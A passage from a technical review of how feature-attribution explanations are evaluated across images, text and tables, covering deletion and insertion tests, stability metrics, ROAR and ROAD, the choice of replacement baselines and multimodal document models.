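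The model's output for the review "Truly superb acting throughout" was 0.90, which fell to 0.60 without "superb". Selecting just that word therefore gives a comprehensiveness of 0.30. If each word contributes a fixed amount, "superb" alone produces an output of 0.80, so the sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

When the attribution ranks the words, comprehensiveness after k removals is the starting output minus the value of the deletion curve at step k. Sufficiency is the starting output minus the value of the insertion curve, provided that both metrics treat missing words the same way. For the four-word review, the values on the deletion curve are 0.60, 0.55, 0.51 and 0.50, which average 0.54, so the average comprehensiveness over the same steps is 0.90 − 0.54 = 0.36. Because the starting output is the same for every attribution of this review, the attribution with the lowest deletion score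 also has the highest average comprehensiveness.

The ranked versions of ERASER's metrics are deletion and insertion under other names, and DeYoung and colleagues say that earlier work on image classifiers inspired these metrics. They differ only in their settings. ERASER removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words instead of every word in turn, so the order of the bottom half has no effect. An evaluator could use the same cut-offs for pixels. The basic versions also accept an unranked selection of words, but they would work just as well with a selection of image patches.

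A better argument for text-specific faithfulness metrics is that removing whole words damages the sentence. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for text, replaces comprehensiveness and sufficiency with "soft" versions that drop random elements of the words' embeddings. In its comparison of eight attribution methods on film reviews, the plain gradient ranked first on both soft metrics and last on a metric that removes the highest-scoring words entirely. Softening the removal can therefore change the ranking substantially, though the results don't show which ranking is right.

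In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) leave every word in place. They add noise to the embeddings of the selected words and search for the smallest amount that changes the prediction. A smaller amount is better, because the prediction should be easiest to change through the words it depends on. This is useful for a parser, a model that works out the grammatical relations in a sentence, because deleting a word breaks the structure it must find. The similarity between the parser's outputs before and after the test was about 0.8 with removal and 0.95 with noise.

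Deletion measures which words support the current prediction, while Yin and colleagues' noise test also detects words that could overturn it. In a review that the model classifies as positive, deleting the word "hate" would not lower the output. But changing "hate" to an even more negative word might reverse the prediction, so the noise test treats "hate" as important.

### Small changes to pixels, words and columns

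Stability metrics depend on what counts as a small change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the attribution for any input within a distance r of the original:

SENS_max = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here Φ(x) is the attribution for the input x, and ‖ ‖ measures the size of a difference. Nobody can try every y, so evaluators draw random samples. If three samples change the attribution by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11, the estimate is the largest change, 0.11. Drawing more samples can raise this estimate but not lower it. Average sensitivity takes the mean, which is 0.06. DFKI's *Helper Functions*, a guide that accompanies the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, describes the mean as the most natural summary and the worst case as a way to quantify robustness.

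A method that returned the same scores for every input would get a perfect 0 on both sensitivity metrics. Yeh and colleagues therefore use sensitivity alongside a faithfulness metric, and they show that moderately smoothing an attribution can improve both sensitivity and faithfulness.

Random noise works well on pixels. Raising a pixel's brightness from 120 to 122 produces another valid image that looks the same, and the difference between two images is easy to calculate from their pixel values. Words can't be changed slightly in this way, because software stores each word as its position in a vocabulary list, and the next word on the list may be unrelated.

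One solution is to add noise to the word's embedding. Because an embedding is a list of numbers, the formula for maximum sensitivity works unchanged. But the noisy embedding usually matches no word, so nobody could type it and the model never saw it in training. An unstable attribution may therefore be weak evidence of how the method behaves on real sentences.

The alternative is to replace words with synonyms. Yin and colleagues change at most a fixed number of words, require the model's output to stay nearly the same, and search for the replacements that most disrupt the explanation's ranking of the words. They measure stability as the correlation between the old and new rankings, so higher is better. In tests with BERT, a widely used language model, on restaurant and business reviews, LIME had the best comprehensiveness of the nine methods at 0.511, but its stability was only 0.002. The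 plain gradient scored 0.273 for comprehensiveness and 0.798 for stability. LIME's low stability may partly reflect its random sampling, which can change the scores it gives to words even when the text stays the same.

Replacing words with synonyms keeps text readable, but evaluators need another way to measure how small a change is. Spelling doesn't help, because words with similar letters can have unrelated meanings. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) use a second neural network to estimate how similar two sentences are in meaning. They divide the change in the attribution by the distance in meaning between the sentences and report the largest ratio.

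In one example, replacing "press" with "hit" in "press the delete key" left the predicted class unchanged, but the correlation between the two sentences' attributions was −0.05. The ratio of the change in attribution to the distance between the sentences was 30. An earlier method, which chose synonyms without considering the context, produced "newspaper the delete key" and a ratio of 1.1. Dividing by distance matters because a large change in attribution is less worrying when the sentence has become nonsense.

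Synonym replacement better tests what a reader would experience, since it compares attributions for sentences that people might write. Embedding noise is easier to standardise, because the ratio for synonyms depends on the network used to measure similarity, and a different network could give a different result for the same attributions.

Tables often mix numeric and categorical columns. Adding noise to an income of £30,000 might give £30,100, which is still a realistic income. But models often read a category such as employment status as a row of zeros and ones, known as a one-hot encoding, in which (1, 0, 0) means employed, (0, 1, 0) self-employed and (0, 0, 1) unemployed. Adding noise to the first of these might produce (0.97, 0.04, −0.02), which describes no possible applicant. A neural network would still respond to the change, but a decision tree that checks whether the first number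 is above 0.5 would not. The tree's attribution could then look perfectly stable only because the noise was too small to cross the threshold.

### Scrambling a model that has no layers

The Model Parameter Randomisation Test relies on a neural network's layers, each of which feeds the next. A common version scrambles the last layer first, then works down, comparing the attribution with the original after each step. This reveals more than scrambling the whole model at once, because if the correlation stays high until the evaluator reaches the lower layers, the attribution did not depend on what the upper layers had learned. However, Arras and colleagues describe randomisation tests as a sanity check, not a direct measure of an explanation's quality for a real prediction.

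Many models for tables are tree ensembles, such as random forests or XGBoost models. A decision tree puts an applicant through a series of checks, such as whether income is above £30,000, and ends at a "leaf" that holds a number. The ensemble averages or adds the numbers from many trees. Each tree takes the row directly as input, so a test that scrambles a model's layers one by one, starting with the last, has no last layer to start with.

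An evaluator testing a tree ensemble has to decide what to scramble instead of network layers. Shuffling the numbers in the leaves keeps every check in place, so an importance score that counts how often the trees use each column would not change. Randomising the checks can create branches that no applicant could reach, such as "income above £30,000" underneath "income below £20,000". The evaluator could also scramble one tree at a time, but would then have to choose the order. In a boosted ensemble, where each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, the early trees often contribute most, so starting with them would change the output faster. All of these tests are workable, but a correlation measured after scrambling 50 trees has no clear equivalent in a network with 12 layers.

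### Redefining the region, the small change and the parameter

Supporters of shared metrics can reply that evaluators could define a region, a small change and a parameter differently for each data type. This works well for regions in text. ERASER borrowed its overlap measure from computer vision, where researchers use it to compare boxes around objects, and applied it to phrases instead.

Poerner and colleagues adapted the Pointing Game to text without human marking. They shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them in groups of ten, and had a model classify each mixture. An attribution scores a hit if its highest-scoring word comes from a document of the predicted class. On the newsgroup posts, a random word was a hit about 20% of the time, while the best methods exceeded 80%. This version also fixes a weakness of human marks, because "Kolstad" would count as a hit if it came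 from an electronics post. It can still score words wrongly, since a positive review can contain negative sentences.

The same method fails for tables. Combining one applicant's income with another's debt produces a row that describes a third applicant. Neither value alone is evidence of repayment or default in the way that a sentence from an electronics post is evidence of the post's topic.

Poerner and colleagues also designed a test that applies only to language. A model reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, and the attribution should give its highest score to the verb's subject. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the subject is "link", not the nearer noun "editor". They compared LIMSSE, their version of LIME for text, with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network. With one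 type of network, LIMSSE scored slightly higher on the mixed newsgroup posts (85% to 82%) but found the subject much less often on the grammar test (62% to 90%). LIMSSE learns from extracts of at most six words, so it can't connect a verb to a distant subject. The adapted Pointing Game did not reveal this weakness, so the grammar test is some of the best evidence for metrics specific to text.

Redefining a small change mostly works for numerical columns. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) generates noise using the covariance of the training data, so columns that normally rise together still do. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) predicts that attributions will look more stable under realistic changes than under random ones, so two stability scores are only comparable if the evaluators generated the changed rows in the same way.

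Small changes are harder to define for categories. Changing "employed" to "self-employed" gives a valid row, but a lender may consider the change major. The evaluator could call a change small whenever the model's output stays about the same. This test could be applied to any data type, but it would treat two applicants as similar if one scored 0.90 because of a high income and the other because of low debt, even though their attributions ought to differ. Yin and colleagues avoid much of this problem by requiring synonyms as well as a similar output, but employment categories rarely have synonyms.

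*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) proposes an attribution method that suggests another way to test stability. The method shifts probability between values that occur in the data, so it leaves the categories intact and works with XGBoost. A stability test could similarly move 5% of the probability from "employed" to the other categories. The change would be numerically small, but the test would then apply to a mixture of applicants rather than the one in the row.

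The most general substitute for parameter randomisation is to shuffle the training labels, retrain the model, and compare the attributions before and after. Arras and colleagues list this as an established test for image classifiers, and it also applies to tree ensembles. It requires the training data, and it tests whether an attribution depends on the relationship the model learned between inputs and labels, whereas scrambling parameters tests whether it depends on a particular trained model. If a tree ensemble finds no pattern in the shuffled labels, it may give every applicant the same output. Methods such as SHAP would then give every column a score of 0, and the correlation with the original attributions would be undefined.

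The Random Logit Test compares the attributions for two classes and needs no scrambling, so it can run on trees without modification. But it is uninformative for a model with only two outcomes, such as repayment and default. The two probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. For SHAP and similar methods, the scores for default are the scores for repayment with the signs reversed, so the correlation between them is −1 whatever the model has learned.

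## What it means to remove a pixel, a word or a table column

A faithfulness metric removes groups of features, but most models can't run on an input with missing values. An image classifier needs a number for every pixel and a bank's model needs a value for every column, so the evaluator has to replace whatever is removed. Supporters of shared metrics treat the replacement as a setting, like the number of pixels to remove at each step. Supporters of separate metrics reply that the replacement determines what the metric measures, and that a replacement that is sensible for a pixel may be meaningless for a word or a column.

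### Why an output can change after a removal

Suppose an evaluator uses a black square to cover the dog's head in a photograph, and a classifier's output for "dog" falls from 0.96 to 0.40. The output may have fallen because the head was important evidence, or because of the square itself, since the classifier was probably not trained on photographs with black squares in them. An input unlike anything in the training data is called out of distribution, and a model's response to it may be arbitrary.

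In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, recognised 76.68% of the intact photographs but only 0.5% of the altered ones. When they trained the same kind of network from scratch on altered photographs, it recognised 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, which suggests that the original network failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

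Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this argument incomplete. They point out that nothing is ambiguous for one particular trained model, because the evaluator replaced some features and the output changed. A network trained on altered images is a different model. They object instead that the result depends on things people don't expect an explanation to reflect. In their example, a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. If the evaluator removes a word by substituting a mask token, a symbol that stands for a hidden word, every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the symbol. The symbol never appeared in the training data, so the output for it depends largely on the model's design and the random numbers that training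 started from. Two equally accurate models could then give "superb" different scores without having learned anything different about the word.

### Filling a gap in a photograph

Evaluators usually replace pixels with zero, the mean colour, a blurred copy of the image, or an estimate from the neighbouring pixels. Zero normally means black, but many classifiers first subtract the average colour, after which zero means grey. A fixed colour can't hide pixels that already have that colour. Replacing a black dog's fur with black changes nothing, so a deletion test scores the fur as unimportant. Fixed colours also leave hard edges around the replaced area. Blurring avoids these edges but keeps broad shapes and colours, so the classifier may still recognise the dog.

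Møller and colleagues describe the standard practice, following *RISE*, as replacing missing pixels with zeros for deletion and with blurred pixels for insertion. The two scores therefore differ in how they represent missing pixels, as well as in whether they remove pixels or add them.

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the problem by retraining. Their metric, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

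1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Lower accuracy is better because it means the attribution found the pixels that carry the information. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative, using a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the uninformative features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were removed and only the informative ones remained.

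On three sets of photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy versions of an attribution, did far better.

The ROAR experiments required 540 altered data sets and five training runs for each combination of method and removal level. ROAR also tests the new classifiers instead of the one the attributions explain. If two parts of an image carry the same information, a new classifier can learn to use whichever part remains, so its accuracy may not fall even though the original classifier relied on the removed part.

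### Estimating a pixel from its neighbours

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed region can reveal the correct label. For example, if a classifier has to identify whether an object is on the left or right of an image, a good attribution highlights the object, and removing the highlighted pixels leaves a grey patch on the same side. A retrained classifier can infer the side from the patch, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good attribution a bad score.

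Rong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network only on the masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an attribution method had selected. For some methods, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their solution is to make the gap hard to see. They estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours twice the weight of the four diagonal ones:

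missing pixel = (sum of direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of diagonal neighbours) / 12

If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 90, the estimate is 480/6 + 360/12 = 110. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to detect the exact averages.

The neighbour estimate made the results much more consistent. Evaluators can remove the most important pixels first or the least important first, and a good attribution method should do well both ways. With a fixed colour and retraining, the two orders ranked eight methods in unrelated ways, with a correlation of −0.01, but with the neighbour estimate the correlation was 0.61. The neighbour estimate also gave similar rankings with and without retraining. When the most important pixels were removed first, the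 correlation between those rankings was 0.84, compared with 0.15 for a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the result Remove and Debias (ROAD). Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

Estimating a removed pixel from its neighbours relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. In a table row that lists age 45, income £30,000 and two children, the same method would replace the income with 23.5, the average of the age and the number of children. The more general method of predicting a missing value from related values also works for tables, but the evaluator has to find out which columns are related.

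Neither ROAR nor ROAD scores image attributions neutrally. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the attributions before scoring them. Blurring uses only the attribution, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78.

Both metrics seem to give better scores when the removed pixels form a compact gap. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random and retrained, and accuracy was still 62%. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same total size, accuracy was 5%. Neither removal used any information about the model. Estimating removed pixels from their neighbours helps little inside a large gap, because the nearest surviving pixels are far away. Tables should not have this bias, since removed columns can't form a compact gap.

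### How far the baseline decides which method wins

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared a much wider range of replacements. They computed attributions for more than 2,000 photographs with over 15 methods, using a ResNet-50 classifier, and evaluated them with 11 baselines:

- four single colours: zero, a random colour, and the mean and median colours of the data set
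- two kinds of random noise, uniform and normal
- three replacements from the photograph itself: its average colour, its pixels in random order, and its pixels shuffled within a small area
- two that break the image down into waves and scramble either their strengths or their positions.

Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of methods by deletion changed so much between baselines that a researcher could choose a baseline to favour a particular method. They show these changes in charts but don't give a single figure for their size. The ranking by insertion, which they tested on 14,000 attributions, was much steadier, but this is worrying because the steadiness comes from starting with an image that consists entirely of baseline. Insertion earns 80% of its score from images that are strongly out of distribution, whereas deletion earns 80% of its score while the image is still a fairly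 normal input for the classifier. A method can therefore do well on insertion by moving the classifier away from the starting image in a few steps.

A vision transformer's deletion rankings were as unstable as ResNet-50's, and its insertion rankings varied more. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a stable alternative, but this didn't solve the problem. The three methods that Møller and colleagues compared kept their order under three replacements, but this wider test suggests that such agreement isn't typical.

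A linear model shows where the instability comes from. Replacing a feature of weight w and value x with a baseline b lowers the output by w(x − b). The Deletion score is lowest when the features that lower the output most are replaced first, so the best order depends on b. With b = 0, the output drops by wx, and Picard and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, RISE, and the gradient multiplied by the input all produce the best order.

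They also state that the plain gradient gives the best order when removal means adding random noise between 0 and 1. A check done for this report suggests this part of the proof has a sign error. Suppose feature A has weight 0.8 and value 2, and feature B has weight 0.5 and value 1, so the output is 2.1.

| First feature to go | Output after replacing it with zero | Average output after adding noise |
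|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| B | 1.60 | 2.35 |

The noise averages 0.5, so it raises the output, especially for the feature with the larger weight. A lower output gives a better deletion score, so B should be removed first, but the gradient ranks A first. The main conclusion holds because the best order still reverses between the two columns.

The formula w(x − b) also shows that an attribution method has an advantage when its baseline matches the metric's. For example, Feature Ablation has this advantage on tables if it and the metric both replace each column's value with the same column mean.

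Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove information without pushing the image too far out of distribution. They measure information removal by how much the classifier's raw outputs shrink, and they measure how far out of distribution the altered image is by the distance between its internal representation in the network and that of the nearest ordinary image. None of the 11 baselines met both conditions, and those that removed more information generally produced images further out of distribution. With some baselines, the classifier confidently assigned a class even to an image made of nothing but baseline.

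Software that paints realistic content into the gap doesn't solve the problem either. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If the evaluator removes the snow, the software is likely to paint more snow, which restores the evidence the classifier uses.

Picard and colleagues propose building a separate baseline image for each classifier. They optimise an image so that the values entering the classifier's last layer are as close to zero as possible, which leaves that layer with no evidence for any class. To keep the result close to natural images, they treat the image as a sum of waves, fix the waves' strengths at the data set's average and change only their positions. This baseline offered a better compromise between the two conditions than the other 11. The images for nine different models looked very different from one another,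 so no single image can serve as an "empty" input for every model. The optimisation may also miss the best solution. Picard and colleagues tested the new baseline against their two conditions but didn't check whether it picks out attributions already known to be correct, so it hasn't been shown to produce better rankings.

### Removing a word

An evaluator who wants to remove "superb" from "Truly superb acting throughout" has at least five options.

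| Method | What the model receives | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | "Truly acting throughout" | The later words move and the grammar may break |
| Padding token | A filler symbol in place of the word | Models normally learn to ignore padding, not to read it |
| Mask token | A symbol for a hidden word | Only some models have trained with one |
| Zero embedding | A list of zeros in place of the word's embedding | No real word has this embedding |
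| Attention mask | The full sentence, with "superb" hidden from the other words | The model may rarely have seen gaps inside a sentence |

Padding makes short texts as long as the others in a batch, and software normally sets the model to ignore it. If the evaluator replaces a word in the middle of a sentence with padding and uses the same setting, the effect is close to masking attention to that word. Otherwise, the model processes a token whose embedding it never learned to use.

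Hase and colleagues compared four of these methods, leaving out padding. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the loss of accuracy in two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They reasoned that if the same words disappear each time, any extra loss comes from the strangeness of the replacement. The mask token and the attention mask reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the mask token did. With RoBERTa, deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask did.

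A fifth method in the comparison used a language model to fill in the missing words and averaged the outputs over the different completions. It was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it should produce the most natural text. This is probably because a language model filling in most of a review will often add opinions the reviewer never expressed.

### Training a model to handle missing words

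Hase and colleagues changed the model's training instead of searching for a better replacement. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets, but accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacement methods almost disappeared.

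The training also changed the metrics' results. On a data set of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that almost always lead to the same prediction. Anchors had the better sufficiency score with the ordinary model (11.9 against 20.0 for LIME, where lower is better), but LIME scored better with the newly trained model (27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors). LIME's score on comprehensiveness, ERASER's other removal metric, was lower after the training. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words whose removal pushes the output towards 0 or 1, which inflates the scores of ordinary models.

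Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this into a way of building models for evaluation. Models such as RoBERTa learn language by predicting masked words, usually with only 12% or 15% of the words masked, and they may lose what they learned about the mask token when they later train on a specific task. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept masking words during that later training. They left half of each batch complete and masked a random share of each text in the other half, from 0% to 100%.

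On 16 data sets, this did not reduce accuracy on complete texts. When every word is masked, the only information left is the text's length, so a model should do at least as well as always choosing the most common class. Ordinary models did worse than that, while the new ones matched it. Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test to compare the models' internal values for masked test texts with those for masked validation texts, and found few signs that the masked inputs were out of distribution.

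Madsen and colleagues then masked words in order of importance and measured the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. On film reviews, masking one word at a time to find its effect scored 51.6%, Integrated Gradients scored 31.8%, and the gradient multiplied by the input scored −3.7%, which is worse than random. All three are versions that distinguish evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. The top-scoring method uses the same masking as the metric, which may explain part of its lead. The researchers could not make a fair comparison with ordinary models, because masked text is out of distribution for those models.

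Most current chatbots predict the next word instead of filling in masked ones, so the technique doesn't transfer to them directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a model that does generate text by filling in masked tokens. It is trained with masking from the start, across more than a trillion tokens, so the mask token comes to mean "no information at this position". Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

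Steerling-8B uses the mask token as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. The model has trained on both ends of the path from the mask to the real word, but never on a blend of, say, 40% word and 60% mask, although the paper describes the whole path as states that the model has trained on. Deletion uses only the two ends, so the mask token suits deletion better than Integrated Gradients.

Researchers evaluating other large language models have not agreed on what should replace removed text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens. These normally mark the end of a text, so they may carry meaning of their own. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses blank spaces. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses an attention mask, because deletion would shift the remaining tokens and require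 the text to be tokenized again. Scores from these three papers are not comparable, even where the formula is the same.

The soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency remove words less abruptly, by setting embeddings to zero at random with a probability that depends on each word's score. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this unfairly favours some methods. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.09. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but if each score is the chance of keeping a word, the first keeps 2.2 words on average and the second keeps 1.42. The first will usually do better on sufficiency because the model receives more of the text.

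Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to the power that makes the average number of words equal across methods. Here, squaring the first set of scores gives exactly the second, so the two methods tie. The comparison is fairer, but the missing words are still zero embeddings, which Hase and colleagues found to be among the stranger replacements.

### Removing a column that is related to another

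The difference between a typical value and a realistic row is easy to see in tables. In an invented data set, height averages 170 cm (standard deviation 10 cm) and weight averages 70 kg (standard deviation 15 kg), with a correlation of 0.8. If the two follow a normal distribution, the average weight at height h is 70 + 0.8 × (15/10) × (h − 170), and the standard deviation around it is 15 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 9 kg. A man of 195 cm who weighs 100 kg has exactly the average weight for his height.

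Suppose a health model calculates a patient's body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and outputs a risk equal to the distance between the BMI and 22, divided by 20. The evaluator wants to remove the patient's weight from the input.

| Replacement for weight | New weight | BMI | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 kg | 26.3 | 0.21 |
| Column mean | 70 kg | 18.4 | 0.18 |
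| One random draw from the column | 40 kg | 10.5 | 0.57 |
| One draw from people of his height | 103 kg | 27.1 | 0.25 |

A random draw could give a weight of 40 kg, since about 2% of the people in the data weigh less. But a man of 195 cm could hardly survive at that weight, so the model is predicting risk for an impossible person. The resulting jump in risk makes his real weight look protective. Averaging many draws doesn't solve this, because about 95% of people his height weigh between 82 and 118 kg, and 79% of random draws from the whole column fall outside that range.

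A conditional draw, which depends on the other columns, avoids creating impossible people but can hide which columns the model uses. Suppose a second model uses only weight and divides it by 200, which gives 0.50 for the same man. A good attribution should rank weight first. The table shows the average output at the start and after each removal.

| Order of removal | Column means | Conditional draws |
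|---|---|---|
| Weight, then height | 0.50, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.35 |
| Height, then weight | 0.50, 0.50, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.35 |

The correct order produces the lower curve when column means replace the removed values. With conditional draws, the two orders tie because a height of 195 cm still implies a weight of about 100 kg. The related column restores the information, just as the painting software restored the snow behind the husky.

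Independent replacement is better for finding which columns the model uses in its calculation, provided the model behaves sensibly on unlikely rows. Conditional replacement shows how the output would change if a column's value were unknown but the row's other values were still known.

Conditional draws also need a second model of how the columns are related. An evaluator can predict weight from height and add a random error, or copy the weight of a similar person. DFKI lists the latter option along with draws from the whole column. With dozens of columns, though, few people are similar in every column, and mistakes in the second model affect the faithfulness score.

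Retraining doesn't remove the difficulty. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applies ROAR to two attribution methods on tabular data, and suggests that combinations of the remaining columns may have made up for the missing ones and limited the loss of accuracy. It also notes that ROAR shows which columns matter to a model's accuracy overall, not to a particular prediction.

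### Categories and missing values

A categorical column has no meaningful mean. If 60% of a bank's applicants are employed, 30% self-employed and 10% unemployed, averaging their one-hot encodings gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which doesn't correspond to any employment status. The evaluator also has to replace all three numbers together, or an applicant could be encoded as both employed and unemployed.

The most common category is a valid replacement, but like black paint on a black dog, it can leave the input unchanged. Most applicants are employed, so replacing "employed" with "employed" would make the column seem irrelevant for them. It is better to try every category and average the outputs, weighted by how common each category is. If the model gives an applicant 0.90 as employed, 0.80 as self-employed and 0.30 as unemployed, the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.81.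 Removing the employment status of an employed applicant then lowers the output by 0.09. This method treats employment as independent of the other columns, so it can still create unlikely combinations, such as an unemployed applicant with a high salary.

Some models for tables accept missing values directly. XGBoost, for example, learns which branch of a tree to follow when a value is blank. If the column had many blanks in the training data, a blank resembles a mask token seen in training. But people often leave a field blank for a reason. If applicants without a regular job tend to skip the income question, the model may learn to associate a blank with risk, and removing a high income would then raise the predicted risk. If the column had no blanks in training, the branch for blanks is a software default unrelated to income.

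A bank could copy the technique for text by blanking out random values during training, with a separate marker to distinguish them from questions that applicants skipped. The model would then learn what to predict when a value is unknown. It would probably also learn to infer the hidden value from related columns, again using height in place of weight.

### Is there one rule for every data type?

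No single baseline value works everywhere. Zero gives a black pixel, an embedding that belongs to no word, or an applicant with no income, which is itself important information. The mean works reasonably well for a numerical column, but it fails for categories, and averaging the embeddings of many words doesn't produce a neutral word. For all three data types, an evaluator can estimate the missing part from the rest, but this can restore the information they meant to remove.

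The most general rule is to use a replacement that the model has learned to treat as missing. In principle this works for pixels, words and columns, and the results for text are strong. But it requires control over the model's training, and the score then applies to the model trained this way, which may not be the one people already use.

For a model that nobody can retrain, the evidence supports a more modest procedure. Evaluators should use the same replacement for every attribution method they compare, and check whether it matches the baseline of one of those methods. They should then repeat the test with several plausible replacements and trust only the differences between methods that persist across them. The procedure is the same for every data type, but the plausible replacements differ, so a document that combines words, images and layout needs a separate list for each.

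## Tasks with several input types or several outputs

Most attribution metrics make three assumptions that hold for an image classifier. The first is that the input is all of one kind, so one baseline and one kind of feature group are enough. The second is that the model has one output of interest, usually the probability of the predicted class. The third is that a fall in that output means the model has lost evidence. A model that reads scanned forms can violate the first two, because it combines words with a picture of the page and may label every word separately. A model that predicts house prices violates the third, because removing an important feature can raise or lower the predicted price.

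Evaluators can still apply the deletion formula in these cases, but they must first decide how to compare a word's score with an image patch's score, or which number represents the output.

### Words and patches in one ranking

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) adapts 13 attribution methods and 17 metrics to scanned documents and tests them with four models on eight data sets. Three data sets are for classifying whole documents, for example as "letter" or "budget". Four are for entity recognition, in which the model labels each word of a form or receipt, for example as part of an item's name. The last is for question answering, in which the model chooses the first and last words of the answer from the page.

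Of the four models, only LayoutLMv3 uses every input type: the text, each word's position in the reading order, the layout (each word's coordinates on the page) and an image of the page. LiLT uses all of these except the image, and BERT and RoBERTa use only text and position.

A page can have 512 tokens, each represented by 768 numbers, and the image adds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 more. Saifullah and colleagues therefore group the text, position and layout features by word, and divide the image into 16 × 16 pixel patches. Each word has one feature group per input type, so an attribution can show that a model uses a word's place on the page rather than the word itself.

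They add up the scores within each group and weight each sum by the size of the smallest group divided by the size of the group being summed.

| Feature group | Numbers in the group | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Image patch | 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 | 1 |
| One-token word | 768 | 1 |
| Three-token word | 3 × 768 = 2,304 | 1/3 |

The weights stop long words from looking important only because they have more scores, but they can also rank groups in the wrong order. Suppose the three tokens of "reimbursement" contribute 0.20 each and the single token of "total" contributes 0.30. If contributions add up, removing "reimbursement" lowers the output by 0.60, twice as much as removing "total". After rescaling, "reimbursement" scores 0.20 and "total" scores 0.30, so a deletion test removes "total" first. This can happen with methods such as Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the change in the output.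 Saifullah and colleagues use the original scores for the Completeness metric, which checks that sum.

All the groups then go into a single ranking, whatever their input type. A deletion test might remove an image patch, then one word's text, then another word's layout, replacing each with the baseline for its type.

A joint ranking also shows which input type a model relies on most, but the result depends heavily on the attribution method. When Saifullah and colleagues tested LayoutLMv3 on RVL-CDIP, a document classification data set, image patches made up 59% of the top 10% of groups and text made up 19% with Occlusion, compared with 18% and 55% with Integrated Gradients. The settings may explain part of this difference, because Occlusion covered eight text tokens at a time but an image area of only one patch.

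### A baseline for each input type

Saifullah and colleagues chose the baselines by experiment:

1. They listed candidates for each input type, such as a mask token, a padding token or a zero embedding for text, and a mean image or random values for the picture.
2. They formed every combination of one candidate per input type.
3. For each combination, they replaced a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the feature groups and measured the model's performance, repeating this with three sets of random choices.
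4. They averaged the results over all the combinations that included a given candidate, and chose the candidate with the smallest loss of performance for each input type.

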